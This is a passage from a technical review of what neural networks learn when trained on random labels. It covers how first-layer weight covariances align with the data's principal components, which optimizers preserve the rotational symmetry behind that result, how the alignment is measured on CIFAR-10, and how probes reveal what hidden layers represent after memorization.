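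The evidence of learning is in the variances. If training makes the weights vary more in some directions than in others, the theorem requires those directions to be the data's principal components. A covariance matrix for filters with 27 weights contains 378 separate numbers. If the data's 27 eigenvalues are distinct, alignment leaves only 27 of these numbers free, namely the variance of the weights along each component. Maennel and colleagues describe them by a function f, the eigenvalue map. If the data have standard deviation σᵢ along component vᵢ, the weights have standard deviation

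f(σᵢ) = √(vᵢᵀ Σ_w vᵢ).

Before training, f is flat. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) describes training similarly, but uses the principal components of the trained weights instead of those of the data. The weights start with about the same variance along each component, and training amplifies some components more than others. Symmetry doesn't determine how f changes, because every possible f is compatible with the symmetry.

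### A case with an exact solution

We can work out the eigenvalue map exactly in a much simpler model than these networks. The model has a single weight vector w and outputs ⟨w, x⟩. The inputs have mean zero, and each of the N training labels is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training minimizes the squared error (1/2N) Σⱼ (⟨w, xⱼ⟩ − yⱼ)² by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights start at zero, and N is large enough for the sample covariance to be close to Σ_x.

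Take a principal component along which the data have variance s. Let w_s be the coordinate of the weight vector along it and x_{j,s} that of input j. Gradient flow gives

dw_s/dt = b_s − s·w_s, with b_s = (1/N) Σⱼ yⱼ x_{j,s}.

Here b_s is the chance covariance between the labels and this component of the inputs. Over all labellings, it has mean zero and variance s/N. The solution of the equation is

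w_s(t) = b_s · (1 − exp(−ts)) / s,

so the variance of the weight over random labellings is

Var(w_s) = (s/N) · (1 − exp(−ts))² / s² = (1 − exp(−ts))² / (Ns).

The values of b_s for different components are uncorrelated, so the weight covariance aligns with the data covariance, as expected from the theorem.

This formula also appears in statistics. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derived the error of weights learned by gradient flow and split it into a part from not fully learning the true relation and a part from fitting noise. With random labels there is no true relation, so only the second part remains, and it equals the expression above.

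The variance is about t²s/N when ts is small, so it rises with s at first, then falls as it approaches 1/(Ns) when ts is large. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives exp(ts) = 1 + 2ts, so the peak is at ts ≈ 1.26. The table shows the variance of the weights for N = 100 at three points in training.

| Data variance s | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.0400 |
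| 1.26 | 0.0001 | 0.0041 | 0.0079 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Early in training, the weights vary most along the components where the data vary most. At time t = 1, the weight variance rises and then falls as the data variance s increases. By t = 10 the order has reversed, and the weights vary most where the data vary least. The weight variance always peaks at s = 1.26/t, so the peak moves towards components with less data variance as training continues.

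Maennel and colleagues observed maps in trained networks that rise and then fall, though sometimes only one half appears. They offer an informal explanation, suggesting that the rising half occurs because a larger data variance acts like a larger learning rate. This is consistent with the toy model, where a weight has moved by about t·b_s early in training, and b_s is typically larger where the inputs vary more.

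To explain the falling half, they suggest that a component with a very large variance would mask the others in the layer's output, and that backpropagation (the procedure that computes the gradients) compensates for this. In CIFAR-10 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, for example, they found a variance of 12.3 along the first principal component and only 1.45 along the second. If the weights varied equally in all directions, the first component would contribute 8.5 times as much as the second to the variance of a neuron's input.

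In the toy model, however, the map falls without any compensation, because each component evolves independently of the others. When the data vary strongly along a component, a small weight is enough to produce an output of a given size, so training settles on a small weight. After long training, w_s = b_s/s, and each component contributes the same amount, 1/N, to the variance of the output. The balance that Maennel and colleagues describe appears as a by-product of fitting each component separately. In a network with ReLUs and several layers, the components affect one another, so compensation could still add to the effect.

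Random initial weights can hide the rise. The general solution in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) contains a second term for the initial weights, which decay at a rate set by the data variance in each direction. If the initial weights have variance ω² in every direction, this term adds ω²exp(−2ts) to the variance. With ω² = 0.01, N = 100 and t = 1, the three values in the table's middle column become 0.0091, 0.0049 and 0.0020. They no longer rise, because the initial weights decay most slowly where the data vary least. In this model, the rising half is visible at small s only once t exceeds 2Nω², so whether a map appears to rise can depend on the scale of the initial weights and the length of training.

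Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, solved a case closer to a real network. Theirs is a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer, which averages each filter's output over all positions in the image. For small initial weights, learning rate η and t steps, they found that the standard deviation of the filters along a component with data variance s is proportional to

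(1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ) / √s.

Up to a constant, this formula is the square root of the toy one, with discrete steps instead of continuous time. Chowers and Weiss also attribute the result to chance correlations between labels and inputs, whose size depends on the data variance. In the limit of long training, the filters whiten the patches, meaning they amplify weak components and shrink strong ones until all contribute equally. The derivation assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which is false for photographs, but Chowers and Weiss report that the formula also fits ordinary nonlinear networks well.

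In both derivations, the labels determine the sign and size of each b_s, and therefore where the weight vector of a particular run ends up. The data variances, N and the training time determine how widely such vectors spread in each direction. The toy model also produces this structure while memorizing almost nothing. After long training, each component accounts for 1/N of the squared labels, so 27 components fitted to 50,000 examples would account for about 0.05%.

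### Which optimizers preserve the symmetry?

Maennel and colleagues write that their proof holds for many optimizers besides plain gradient descent, including momentum, Nesterov's method, weight decay, AdaGrad and Adam. They also state that the optimizer must not depend on the coordinate system of the input. Momentum, Nesterov's method and weight decay meet this condition because they only add gradients and weights and multiply them by scalars, but AdaGrad and Adam in their usual forms do not meet it.

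Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its squared gradient. It moves the weight by −ηm/√v, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. AdaGrad also divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its past size. This scaling is a problem because, as *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains, squaring a vector's coordinates does not commute with rotating the vector.

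On its first step, Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient, so the direction of the step depends only on the gradient's signs. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Adam then moves the weights in the direction −(1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam moves in the direction −(1, 1) in the rotated coordinates. In the original coordinates, this is −(1.41, 0), which points along the first axis. Gradient descent would take the same step in both coordinate systems.

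Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, found that for fully connected networks, gradient descent with momentum commutes with all rotations of the input, while Adam and AdaGrad commute with reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations*, proved that these signed permutations are the only orthogonal transformations that commute with standard Adam for every sequence of gradients.

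The alignment proof therefore fails for Adam in general, but it still works when signed permutations are enough to determine the eigenvectors. This is the case when the principal components lie along the coordinate axes, meaning the input coordinates are uncorrelated. It is also the case in the two-pixel example, where the required reflections either swap the pixels or swap them and reverse their signs.

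In the toy model, a single Adam step from zero can leave the weights out of alignment with the data. If two inputs have variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1, the first principal component of the data is at 17 degrees to the first axis. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to b, whose covariance over random labellings is Σ_x/N, so the weights are aligned. Adam moves each weight by +η or −η according to the sign of its entry in b, so both weights have variance η². For large N, b is nearly normal, and the covariance of the two signs is (2/π) arcsin(0.5), or 1/3. The covariance matrix of the weights then has its first eigenvector at 45 degrees, 28 degrees away from that of the data.

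The error is smaller for photographs, because neighbouring pixels have similar variances. For three pixels in a row, each with variance 1, and covariances of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.8 between the outer two, the same calculation gives an error of about half a degree. The calculation covers only the first training step, so it doesn't rule out a larger error later.

Singh gives a general test that applies directly to the first layer. If we write the layer's weights as a matrix with one row per neuron, rotating the inputs multiplies this matrix on the right by an orthogonal matrix. An optimizer passes the test if the rotation multiplies its update by the same orthogonal matrix. Singh used the test to study a different symmetry, in models that multiply two weight matrices together, but the algebra is the same. The table combines Singh's results with the exceptions that Maennel and colleagues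 and Li, Zhang and Arora name.

| Training rule | Commutes with all rotations of the input? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Yes | It only adds and scales gradients |
| L2 penalty (weight decay) | Yes | Rotation preserves the length of a weight vector |
| Adam with one step size shared by all weights | Yes | The average squared gradient does not depend on the coordinates |
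| Muon, which sets the singular values of the update matrix to 1 | Yes | Rotation leaves singular values unchanged |
| Shampoo, which rescales gradients with whole matrices | Yes | The matrices rotate with the gradients |
| Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adafactor | No | They rescale using squares of individual coordinates |
| SignSGD, Lion | No | They use the signs of individual coordinates |
| L1 penalty | No | The sum of absolute values depends on the coordinates |
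| Exponentiated gradient | No | It multiplies each weight by an exponential of its own gradient |

An L1 penalty is 1 for the weight vector (1, 0) but about 1.41 for the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, so it favours weight vectors that lie along the axes. Maennel and colleagues exclude exponentiated gradient and L1 penalties on the first layer, for a reason that also applies to Adam and AdaGrad.

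A small change to Adam restores the rotational symmetry. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that AdaSGD commutes with rotations. AdaSGD replaces Adam's separate average of squared gradients for each parameter with a single average shared by all of them. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) uses one average per vector. One average for each neuron's weight vector would be enough for the alignment proof, since rotation preserves the length of that vector's gradient.

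The initial weights must satisfy the same condition. Weights drawn independently from a normal distribution do, but weights drawn independently from a uniform distribution over an interval do not, because they fill a cube, which most rotations change. The covariance of the uniform weights is still a multiple of the identity, so they start out aligned, but the proof no longer guarantees that they stay aligned.

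Maennel and colleagues trained the networks in their main experiments by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the mistake about Adam doesn't affect those results. It does matter for anyone who applies the theorem to a network trained with Adam. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) show in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that rotating the data can change what such a network learns. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to separate two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, but after they rotated the data by less than six degrees, it learned a straight one that was worse than the boundary from gradient descent. The boundary from gradient descent turned with the data. The labels in this task were real, so the experiment is evidence about how Adam responds to rotation, but not about training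 on random labels.

In larger networks, the effect of rotation on Adam depends on which weights are rotated together. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates without changing the networks. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2, a small language model, and by 96% for an image transformer, but hardly at all for ResNet-50. Rotating each neuron's incoming weights only among themselves caused no significant slowdown in any of the three. This case is the closest to the alignment proof, which also rotates each neuron's incoming weights. It suggests that the pixel coordinates have little effect on how fast Adam trains the first layer. But two runs can be equally fast and still end with different weight covariances, so alignment under Adam has to be measured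 separately.

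## How closely do trained image networks show this alignment?

On CIFAR-10, Maennel and colleagues found approximate alignment in the first layer with both true and random labels. Measuring the angle between each principal component of the data and the corresponding eigenvector of the weight covariance is an unreliable test for alignment, because these angles can be large even when the underlying distributions are perfectly aligned.

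### Why angles can mislead

A covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of filters contains sampling error, and eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are very sensitive to it. Suppose we draw n points from a normal distribution with variance λ along one axis and 1 along the other, and estimate the directions of the axes from the points. For large n, the typical error in radians is about

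√λ / (|λ − 1| √n).

With λ = 11, 100 points are enough to find the axes to within about 2 degrees. With λ = 1.1, the same precision takes 100,000 points. At λ = 1, every direction is an eigenvector, so the angle is meaningless. Two samples from the same distribution can therefore have very different eigenvectors, and an angle-based measure would count them as misaligned.

### The misalignment score

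Maennel and colleagues instead measure how far the weight covariance B is from the nearest matrix that is perfectly aligned with the data. The distance between B and an aligned matrix Σ is

½ tr(Σ⁻¹B + B⁻¹Σ) − d,

where d is the number of weights in a filter and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is large when samples from normal distributions with covariances Σ and B are easy to tell apart. If the data's eigenvalues are distinct, with unit eigenvectors v₁ to v_d, the smallest distance to any aligned Σ is

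M = Σᵢ √(vᵢᵀBvᵢ · vᵢᵀB⁻¹vᵢ) − d.

Each square root is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if vᵢ is an eigenvector of B. The score is therefore zero for perfect alignment and positive otherwise. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the score.

If a matrix B has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and its eigenvectors match those of the data, the score is √(4 × ¼) + √(1 × 1) − 2 = 0. If its eigenvectors are rotated 45 degrees from the data's, both data eigenvectors have vᵀBv = 2.5 and vᵀB⁻¹v = 0.625, so each square root is 1.25 and the score is 0.5. With eigenvalues of 1.1 and 1, the same rotation gives a score of only 0.002 because it hardly changes the matrix.

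If all the eigenvalues of B are equal, as they are on average before training, the score is zero for any choice of directions. So unless other directions score higher, a low score doesn't show that the first layer has learned anything about the data.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Maennel and colleagues made this comparison in a small network with 256 convolutional filters of 3 by 3 pixels and a fully connected layer of 64 units, trained for 40 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. During training, they measured how misaligned the covariance of the filters was with the 27 principal components of the image patches, and with 27 random perpendicular directions. The misalignment score was far lower for the principal components than for the random directions throughout training, with both random and true labels. The weights had thus come to vary more in some directions than in others, and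 those directions were related to the principal components.

Even perfect alignment would not give a score of zero, because 256 filters are too few to estimate a 27-dimensional covariance matrix precisely. If the filters were drawn independently from a normal distribution with perfectly aligned covariance, the expected score would be about 1.5. The random directions are also a weak baseline. They look like noise, whereas the leading principal components of image patches are smooth patterns, so any process that favours smooth filters would give a lower score for the principal components than for the random directions.

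To see the alignment directly, Maennel and colleagues trained 70 wide ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections and many filters per layer) on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They enlarged the first layer's filters to 5 by 5 pixels and pooled all 4,480 of them, 64 from each network. They compared the ten leading eigenvectors of the weight covariance with the principal components of the image patches, looking for pairs with an inner product above 0.4. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if perpendicular.

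Some weight eigenvectors matched one principal component, while others matched a combination of two. The two leading weight eigenvectors, which had similar eigenvalues (0.019 and 0.017), spanned nearly the same plane as two principal components. They were rotated by about 45 degrees within that plane, so each was a nearly equal mixture of the two components. An angle-based measure would have counted this rotation as a failure of alignment.

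The threshold of 0.4 is lenient, since a component that barely passes it accounts for only 16% of the eigenvector's squared length. Still, chance matches should be rare, because unrelated directions in 75 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.12. Individual filters do not obviously resemble the principal components, so the alignment appears only when many filters are pooled.

To check how precisely such a test can measure the weight eigenvectors, Maennel and colleagues compared two separate groups of 30 of these networks, with 1,920 filters in each group. They also split the CIFAR-10 images into two halves of 30,000 and compared the principal components of the patches from each half. The table lists the inner products between corresponding eigenvectors.

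| Rank | Agreement between the two halves of the images | Agreement between the two groups of networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999996 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 0.99969 | 0.861 |
| 6 | 0.99970 | 0.861 |
| 8 | 0.99988 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.99030 | 0.811 |
| 11 | 0.99969 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.645 |

The principal components of the data are almost the same in both halves of the images, since each half contains about 27 million patches. The first weight eigenvectors of the two groups differ by 13 degrees, and the eleventh by 53 degrees. The fifth and sixth eigenvectors have nearly equal eigenvalues, and each is mostly a mixture of the other group's fifth and sixth.

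This compares weights with other weights, so it isn't evidence of alignment with the data. It limits how precisely anyone could test the alignment with this many filters. For the weaker components, even a perfectly aligned weight distribution would produce large angles.

### The measured eigenvalue maps

Maennel and colleagues first measured the eigenvalue map f under nearly ideal conditions. This map relates the spread of the weights to that of the data. In each of three settings, they trained five fully connected networks with two hidden layers on normally distributed inputs with ten random classes.

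| Input dimensions | Data variances | Units in hidden layers | Training examples | Shape of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 2,048 and 256 | 10,000 | Falls |
| 30 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 2,048 and 256 | 10,000 | Rises, then falls |
| 30 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 256 and 256 | 2,000 | Rises |

The toy model from the previous section allows all three shapes. Its peak moves as training continues, so a narrow range of data variances may lie entirely on one side of the peak. A small training set also produces larger chance correlations between inputs and labels, which makes the rise easier to see above the random initial weights. But the settings differ in several respects, so we can't tell which difference matters. Width alone doesn't determine the shape, because in another 50 networks with two layers of 256 units and the same 30 data variances, the map rose and then fell.

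In all these networks, the map was close to a smooth curve. Maennel and colleagues give an informal reason for this. Swapping two components with nearly equal variances barely changes the distribution of the data, so it should barely change the distribution of the trained weights. The weight variances along the two components should therefore be close too.

On CIFAR-10, they measured the map after 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs in a network with the same design as the one they had scored. The map again rose and then fell, though less smoothly, and had a similar shape with true labels.

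Maennel and colleagues expected this similarity because small patches carry little information about the class. A 3 by 3 patch of blue could be sky behind an airplane or water beneath a ship. This explanation is plausible, but the near-independence of single patches doesn't prove it, because all the patches of an image together determine its label, and each update to a filter sums contributions from every position in the image. In any case, alignment is not a sign of memorization, since networks trained on true labels show it too.

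### How far real images depart from the theory

Proposition 1 assumes that patches are normally distributed and independent, and photographs violate both assumptions. To find out which matters more, Maennel and colleagues moved from ideal data to real images in steps. They cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 27 by 27 pixels and used a network whose first-layer filters moved three pixels at a time, so that its 3 by 3 patches didn't overlap.

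They began with normally distributed patches with the same covariance as real ones, and the map rose and fell as expected. Next, they gave each position in the image its own covariance, because light blue, for instance, is more common at the top. They then used real patches, but shuffled them so that neighbouring patches came from different images. Neither change affected the map much.

The map changed noticeably only with the original images, where neighbouring patches belong together, and it no longer simply rose and fell. It departed further from the ideal curve when the filters moved only one or two pixels at a time, so that the patches overlapped. Correlation between patches is therefore a bigger problem for the theory than the non-normal distribution of pixel values. This matters in practice because most convolutional networks use overlapping patches. The experiment tracked only the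 shape of the map, however, and did not measure how far the eigenvectors move out of alignment.

Reviewers of the paper by Maennel and colleagues for the machine learning conference NeurIPS raised related objections. One expected larger filters to increase the misalignment because their patches are more strongly correlated. Neighbouring 3 by 3 patches share six of their nine pixels, while neighbouring 5 by 5 patches share 20 of 25. The results from the 70 wide ResNets show that some alignment remains with 5 by 5 filters, but not whether it is weaker than with 3 by 3 filters. The same reviewer asked for experiments with data augmentation, which the paper had left out. Another found the explanation for the shape of the map unclear and said that experiments could have tested it. A third noted that the formal analysis covers only the first layer. All four reviewers nevertheless accepted the main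 result, and one said that it seems to hold well beyond the narrow case in the proof.

### Later work on weight covariances

Later researchers have found regular weight covariances in many kinds of networks, but mostly in ones trained on true labels. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) studied networks whose filters each process a single channel, the output of one filter in the previous layer. They drew the initial filters of new networks from a normal distribution with the covariance of trained filters. This usually improved accuracy over standard initialization, even when the trained network was narrower or had fewer layers than the new one. They also built a simple formula for such covariances from bell-shaped curves, which worked about as well or better. Since the formula uses no labels or images, much of the structure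 in these filters probably doesn't depend on the particular task.

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Florentin Guth, Brice Ménard and two colleagues examined deeper layers, again with true labels. Each network's neurons form a different coordinate system, so the researchers first rotated one network's activations to match another's as closely as possible. After this rotation, the weight covariances of networks with different initial weights had the same leading eigenvectors. Most of their networks used fixed spatial filters and learned only how to combine channels.

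They also tested for a counterpart of the first-layer alignment in hidden layers, by measuring how well the principal components of a layer's inputs describe its weights. In 50 networks with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, these components captured nearly as much of the weight variance as the weights' own principal components, especially in the earlier layers. But a hidden layer's inputs come from the trained layers below it, so the labels could have influenced those inputs.

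Training stretched the cloud of weight vectors but kept the neurons' relative positions, so undoing the stretch nearly recovered the initial weights. If first-layer filters behave the same way, this would explain why single filters look random even when their covariance is aligned with the data. The covariances also contained most of what the networks had learned. Wide networks with new weights drawn at random from normal distributions with these covariances reached 85% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% for the trained network. On ImageNet, this normal approximation was inadequate at practical widths.

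A much larger survey, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), also left out random labels. It covered more than 1,200 models, including language models and image transformers, and found that models with the same architecture have much of their weight variation in a few shared directions. Many of these models started from the same pre-trained weights, which could account for part of the similarity. The paper leaves controlled experiments on the causes to future work.

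In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet and computed the covariance of the filters' spatial patterns in each layer, averaged over channels. The leading eigenvectors were nearly the same in every layer except the first, which had a different set. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar eigenvectors, and a network trained on random labels without data augmentation had slightly distorted versions of them. Guth and Ménard compared the eigenvectors with one another and not with the principal components of the images, so this result doesn't replicate the first-layer alignment. It does show that most of the spatial structure in deeper filters can arise without informative labels.

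The weights that combine channels depend more on the labels. Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial filters and trained networks on small ImageNet images with either true labels or one of two sets of random labels. They rescaled their similarity measure so that 0 corresponds to a randomly rotated covariance and 1 to the agreement expected between two networks with the same underlying covariance. Networks trained on different random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer, but the similarity between networks trained on random and true labels was only about 0.2.

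*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports another difference in the deeper layers, whose weights were concentrated in a few directions with true labels but spread over many more with random labels.

The two sets of random labels were different, so they can't explain the similarity between the networks trained on them. That similarity may come partly from data augmentation, which Guth and Ménard used in the channel experiments. The networks were trained on flipped and shifted copies of each image with the same label, so ignoring flips and small shifts helped them fit any set of random labels.

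## What do the hidden layers represent after training on random labels?

To measure how much a hidden layer's output reveals about an image, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the layer's activations. They freeze the trained network, record the layer's activations for the training images, fit the probe to them, and count how many test images it classifies correctly. If the network trained on random labels and the probe uses the true ones, the probe's accuracy measures how well the layer separates classes that played no part in the network's training.

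### Why an untrained network is the baseline

A probe on an untrained network does far better than the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes, because random weights roughly preserve the distances between images. Suppose a layer has m neurons whose weights are independent normal draws with variance 1/m. For two images x and x′, the squared distance between their lists of weighted sums is ‖x − x′‖² on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/m), or about 6% for 512 neurons. The ReLU distorts these distances, but similar images still get similar activations. The probe can use this similarity because photographs that look alike belong to the same class more often than chance. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of learning only if it is higher than that of a probe on the same network before training.

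A low score is also ambiguous, because a probe can use only information in a suitable form. Its accuracy may fall to chance even though a more complex classifier could still recover the classes.

### When every label is random

In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) probed a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, before and after it memorized random labels for CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. For each test image, they found the 20 training images with the most similar activations and predicted the most common true class among them. The table gives the accuracy in percent at seven successive points in the network.

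| Point in the network | Before training | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 36.5 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 36.2 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 40.2 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 38.4 | 10.5 |
| 7 (last) | 24.2 | 10.5 |

Before training, accuracy is nearly the same at the first six points. After training, it has barely fallen at the earliest point, drops by half between the third and the fourth, and reaches chance at the end. It has not risen anywhere, so the 34.3% in the earliest layer comes from similarity that random filters already passed on. This doesn't contradict the findings on alignment. Training can stretch the distribution of first-layer filters along the principal components of the data without making the classes any easier to separate. (With data augmentation, the same probe gives very different results, which a later section covers.)

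A probe for ten classes could miss information that matters for other tasks. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) used a measure that needs no labels, called information imbalance, in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. For each of N images, they found the image's nearest neighbour in representation A, then ranked that neighbour by its distance from the image in representation B. The imbalance Δ(A→B) is the average rank times 2/N, so with 2,000 images and an average rank of 100, it is 0.1. It is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 if the two representations are unrelated. A is more informative than B if Δ(A→B) is smaller than Δ(B→A), because A then predicts B better than B predicts A.

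Umar and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on between 4,000 and 40,000 MNIST digits, and increased the number of weights in proportion to the number of images. With about five weights per image, a hidden layer trained on random labels was about as informative as one with fixed random weights. With 20 or 30 weights per image, the layer trained on random labels became less informative than the fixed one as the networks and datasets grew. Layers trained on true labels remained about as informative as the fixed layers throughout. A classifier fitted to the true labels also did better with features from the fixed layers than with features from layers trained on random labels, though the gap was smaller in networks with more weights per image.

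These networks have only one hidden layer, so the layer that receives the pixels also has to separate similar images with different labels. In the ResNet, the later layers can do this while the early ones stay almost unchanged. In both experiments, memorizing random labels made the affected layers worse than untrained ones for recognizing the true classes.

Training on random labels can still give a network properties that come from the images. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) examines closure, the tendency to treat the fragments of a shape like the complete shape. A network trained on shuffled labels showed a weaker closure effect than one trained on true labels, but still clearly above zero. The paper attributes the remaining effect to structure in the images. This result is compatible with the drop in probe accuracy, because a network can show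 closure without separating the classes well.

Some networks keep much more class information than the ResNet did. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, devised a probe called the minimum angle subspace classifier, which works as follows:

- For each class, it collects the activations of all training images with that label and adds the negative of each one, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
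- It finds the principal components of this cloud and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. These components span a subspace for the class.
- It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace forms the smallest angle with the image's activation vector.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the horizontal axis as the subspace for class A and the vertical axis as the subspace for class B. An image with activations (3, 4) is 53 degrees from the horizontal axis and 37 degrees from the vertical axis, so the probe chooses B.

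Ketha and Ramaswamy trained several networks on entirely random labels and then fitted the probe with the true labels. The probe reached 95% test accuracy in the last hidden layer of a fully connected network trained on MNIST. In a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it reached 69%. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 4%, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes. The outputs of all three networks were only as accurate as guessing.

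Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so 95% is weak evidence of what training added. The Fashion-MNIST network had fitted only 83% of its random labels, so memorization was incomplete. Ketha and Ramaswamy report that with true labels, their probe did better on the trained network than on an untrained one in at least one layer of every network they tested. This criterion is lenient, because one better layer is enough, but the result still conflicts with the other two studies, in which training on random labels never improved on random weights. The studies used different probes and architectures, and nobody has determined which difference matters.

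### Dimension and rank

Probes measure how well a layer separates known classes, but one can also measure the shape of the cloud that the activations form. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe it, even if it is curved. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three dimensions.

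Their estimator uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, then in a cloud of dimension d

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In ten dimensions, this happens for only one point in a thousand, because a high-dimensional cloud has many points at nearly the same distance. If μᵢ is the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's for point i, the dimension that best fits N observed ratios is N / Σ log μᵢ. With a limited number of points, the method underestimates dimensions above about 20.

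In convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the intrinsic dimension of the representations typically rose in the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output. In an untrained network, it hardly changed from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, once with true labels and once with shuffled ones. With true labels, the dimension fell from about 13 in the pixels to a low value in the last layers. With shuffled labels, the network again reached zero training error, but the dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network. In the output layer it came close to ten, the maximum for ten outputs.

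A likely reason is that a network trained on true labels can discard most differences between two pictures of a 7, while one trained on shuffled labels has to keep them. The comparison comes from one small network, but like the nearest-neighbour probe on CIFAR-10, it shows the change in the later layers.

This fits the earlier finding that the weights of deeper layers spread over more directions with random labels than with true ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, reports this difference for a fully connected network, a VGG and an LSTM (a network that processes sequences). It suggests that true labels concentrate the weights in fewer directions because images within a class share structure.

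The thesis also examines whether adjacent layers align. Each weight matrix amplifies some input directions more than others and maps them to particular output directions. Two adjacent layers align if the strongest output directions of the first match the strongest input directions of the second. The middle layers became aligned and stayed so when trained on true labels, but with random labels the alignment appeared early and later vanished. This suggests that some structure forms whatever the labels are, and that memorization later disrupts it. The effect was clearest in the fully connected network and weaker in the other two, and the LSTM never fitted all of its random labels.

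### When only some labels are random

Partly random labels still carry information about the classes. Suppose each CIFAR-10 label has an 80% chance of being replaced by a class drawn at random. Of the images now labelled "frog", 28% are really frogs, while each of the other nine classes makes up only 8%. Any method that averages over many images can therefore learn what frogs look like. If we replace every label, each class makes up 10% of the images labelled "frog", so averaging reveals nothing about what frogs look like.

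Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to mislabelled images in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. In their main experiments, they randomized half the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, until it had memorized them. At each layer, they treated the activations of each class as a cloud of points. They estimated how many clouds the layer can hold per dimension before a flat boundary can no longer reliably divide them into two arbitrary groups. A high value means the clouds are compact and easy to separate.

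The researchers measured how easily the mislabelled images could be separated, first grouping them by random label and then by true class. When test accuracy peaked, the images were well separated by true class, especially in the deeper layers, even though training was pushing the outputs towards the wrong labels. Grouped by random label, they were no easier to separate than the theoretical minimum. By the end of training, the last layers separated the images by random label and had partly mixed the true classes again, while the early layers had hardly changed. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training restored generalization, which confirms that the changes in those layers were mostly responsible for its loss.

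Umar and colleagues found an even sharper boundary in wide convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With moderate label noise, the last hidden layer was almost equivalent to that of a network trained on clean labels. Information loss appeared only in the ten scores just before the softmax.

Ketha and Ramaswamy measured how much a probe can recover from such networks. Here they fitted the probe with the same partly random labels used to train the network, so the probe had no additional information. The table gives test accuracy on true classes in percent, with the probe applied to the layer that gave the best result on the test set.

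| Network and dataset | Classifier | 20% replaced | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Network | 87.4 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 32.1 |
| | Probe | 96.9 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Network | 77.7 | 61.4 | 43.3 | 25.6 |
| | Probe | 83.6 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
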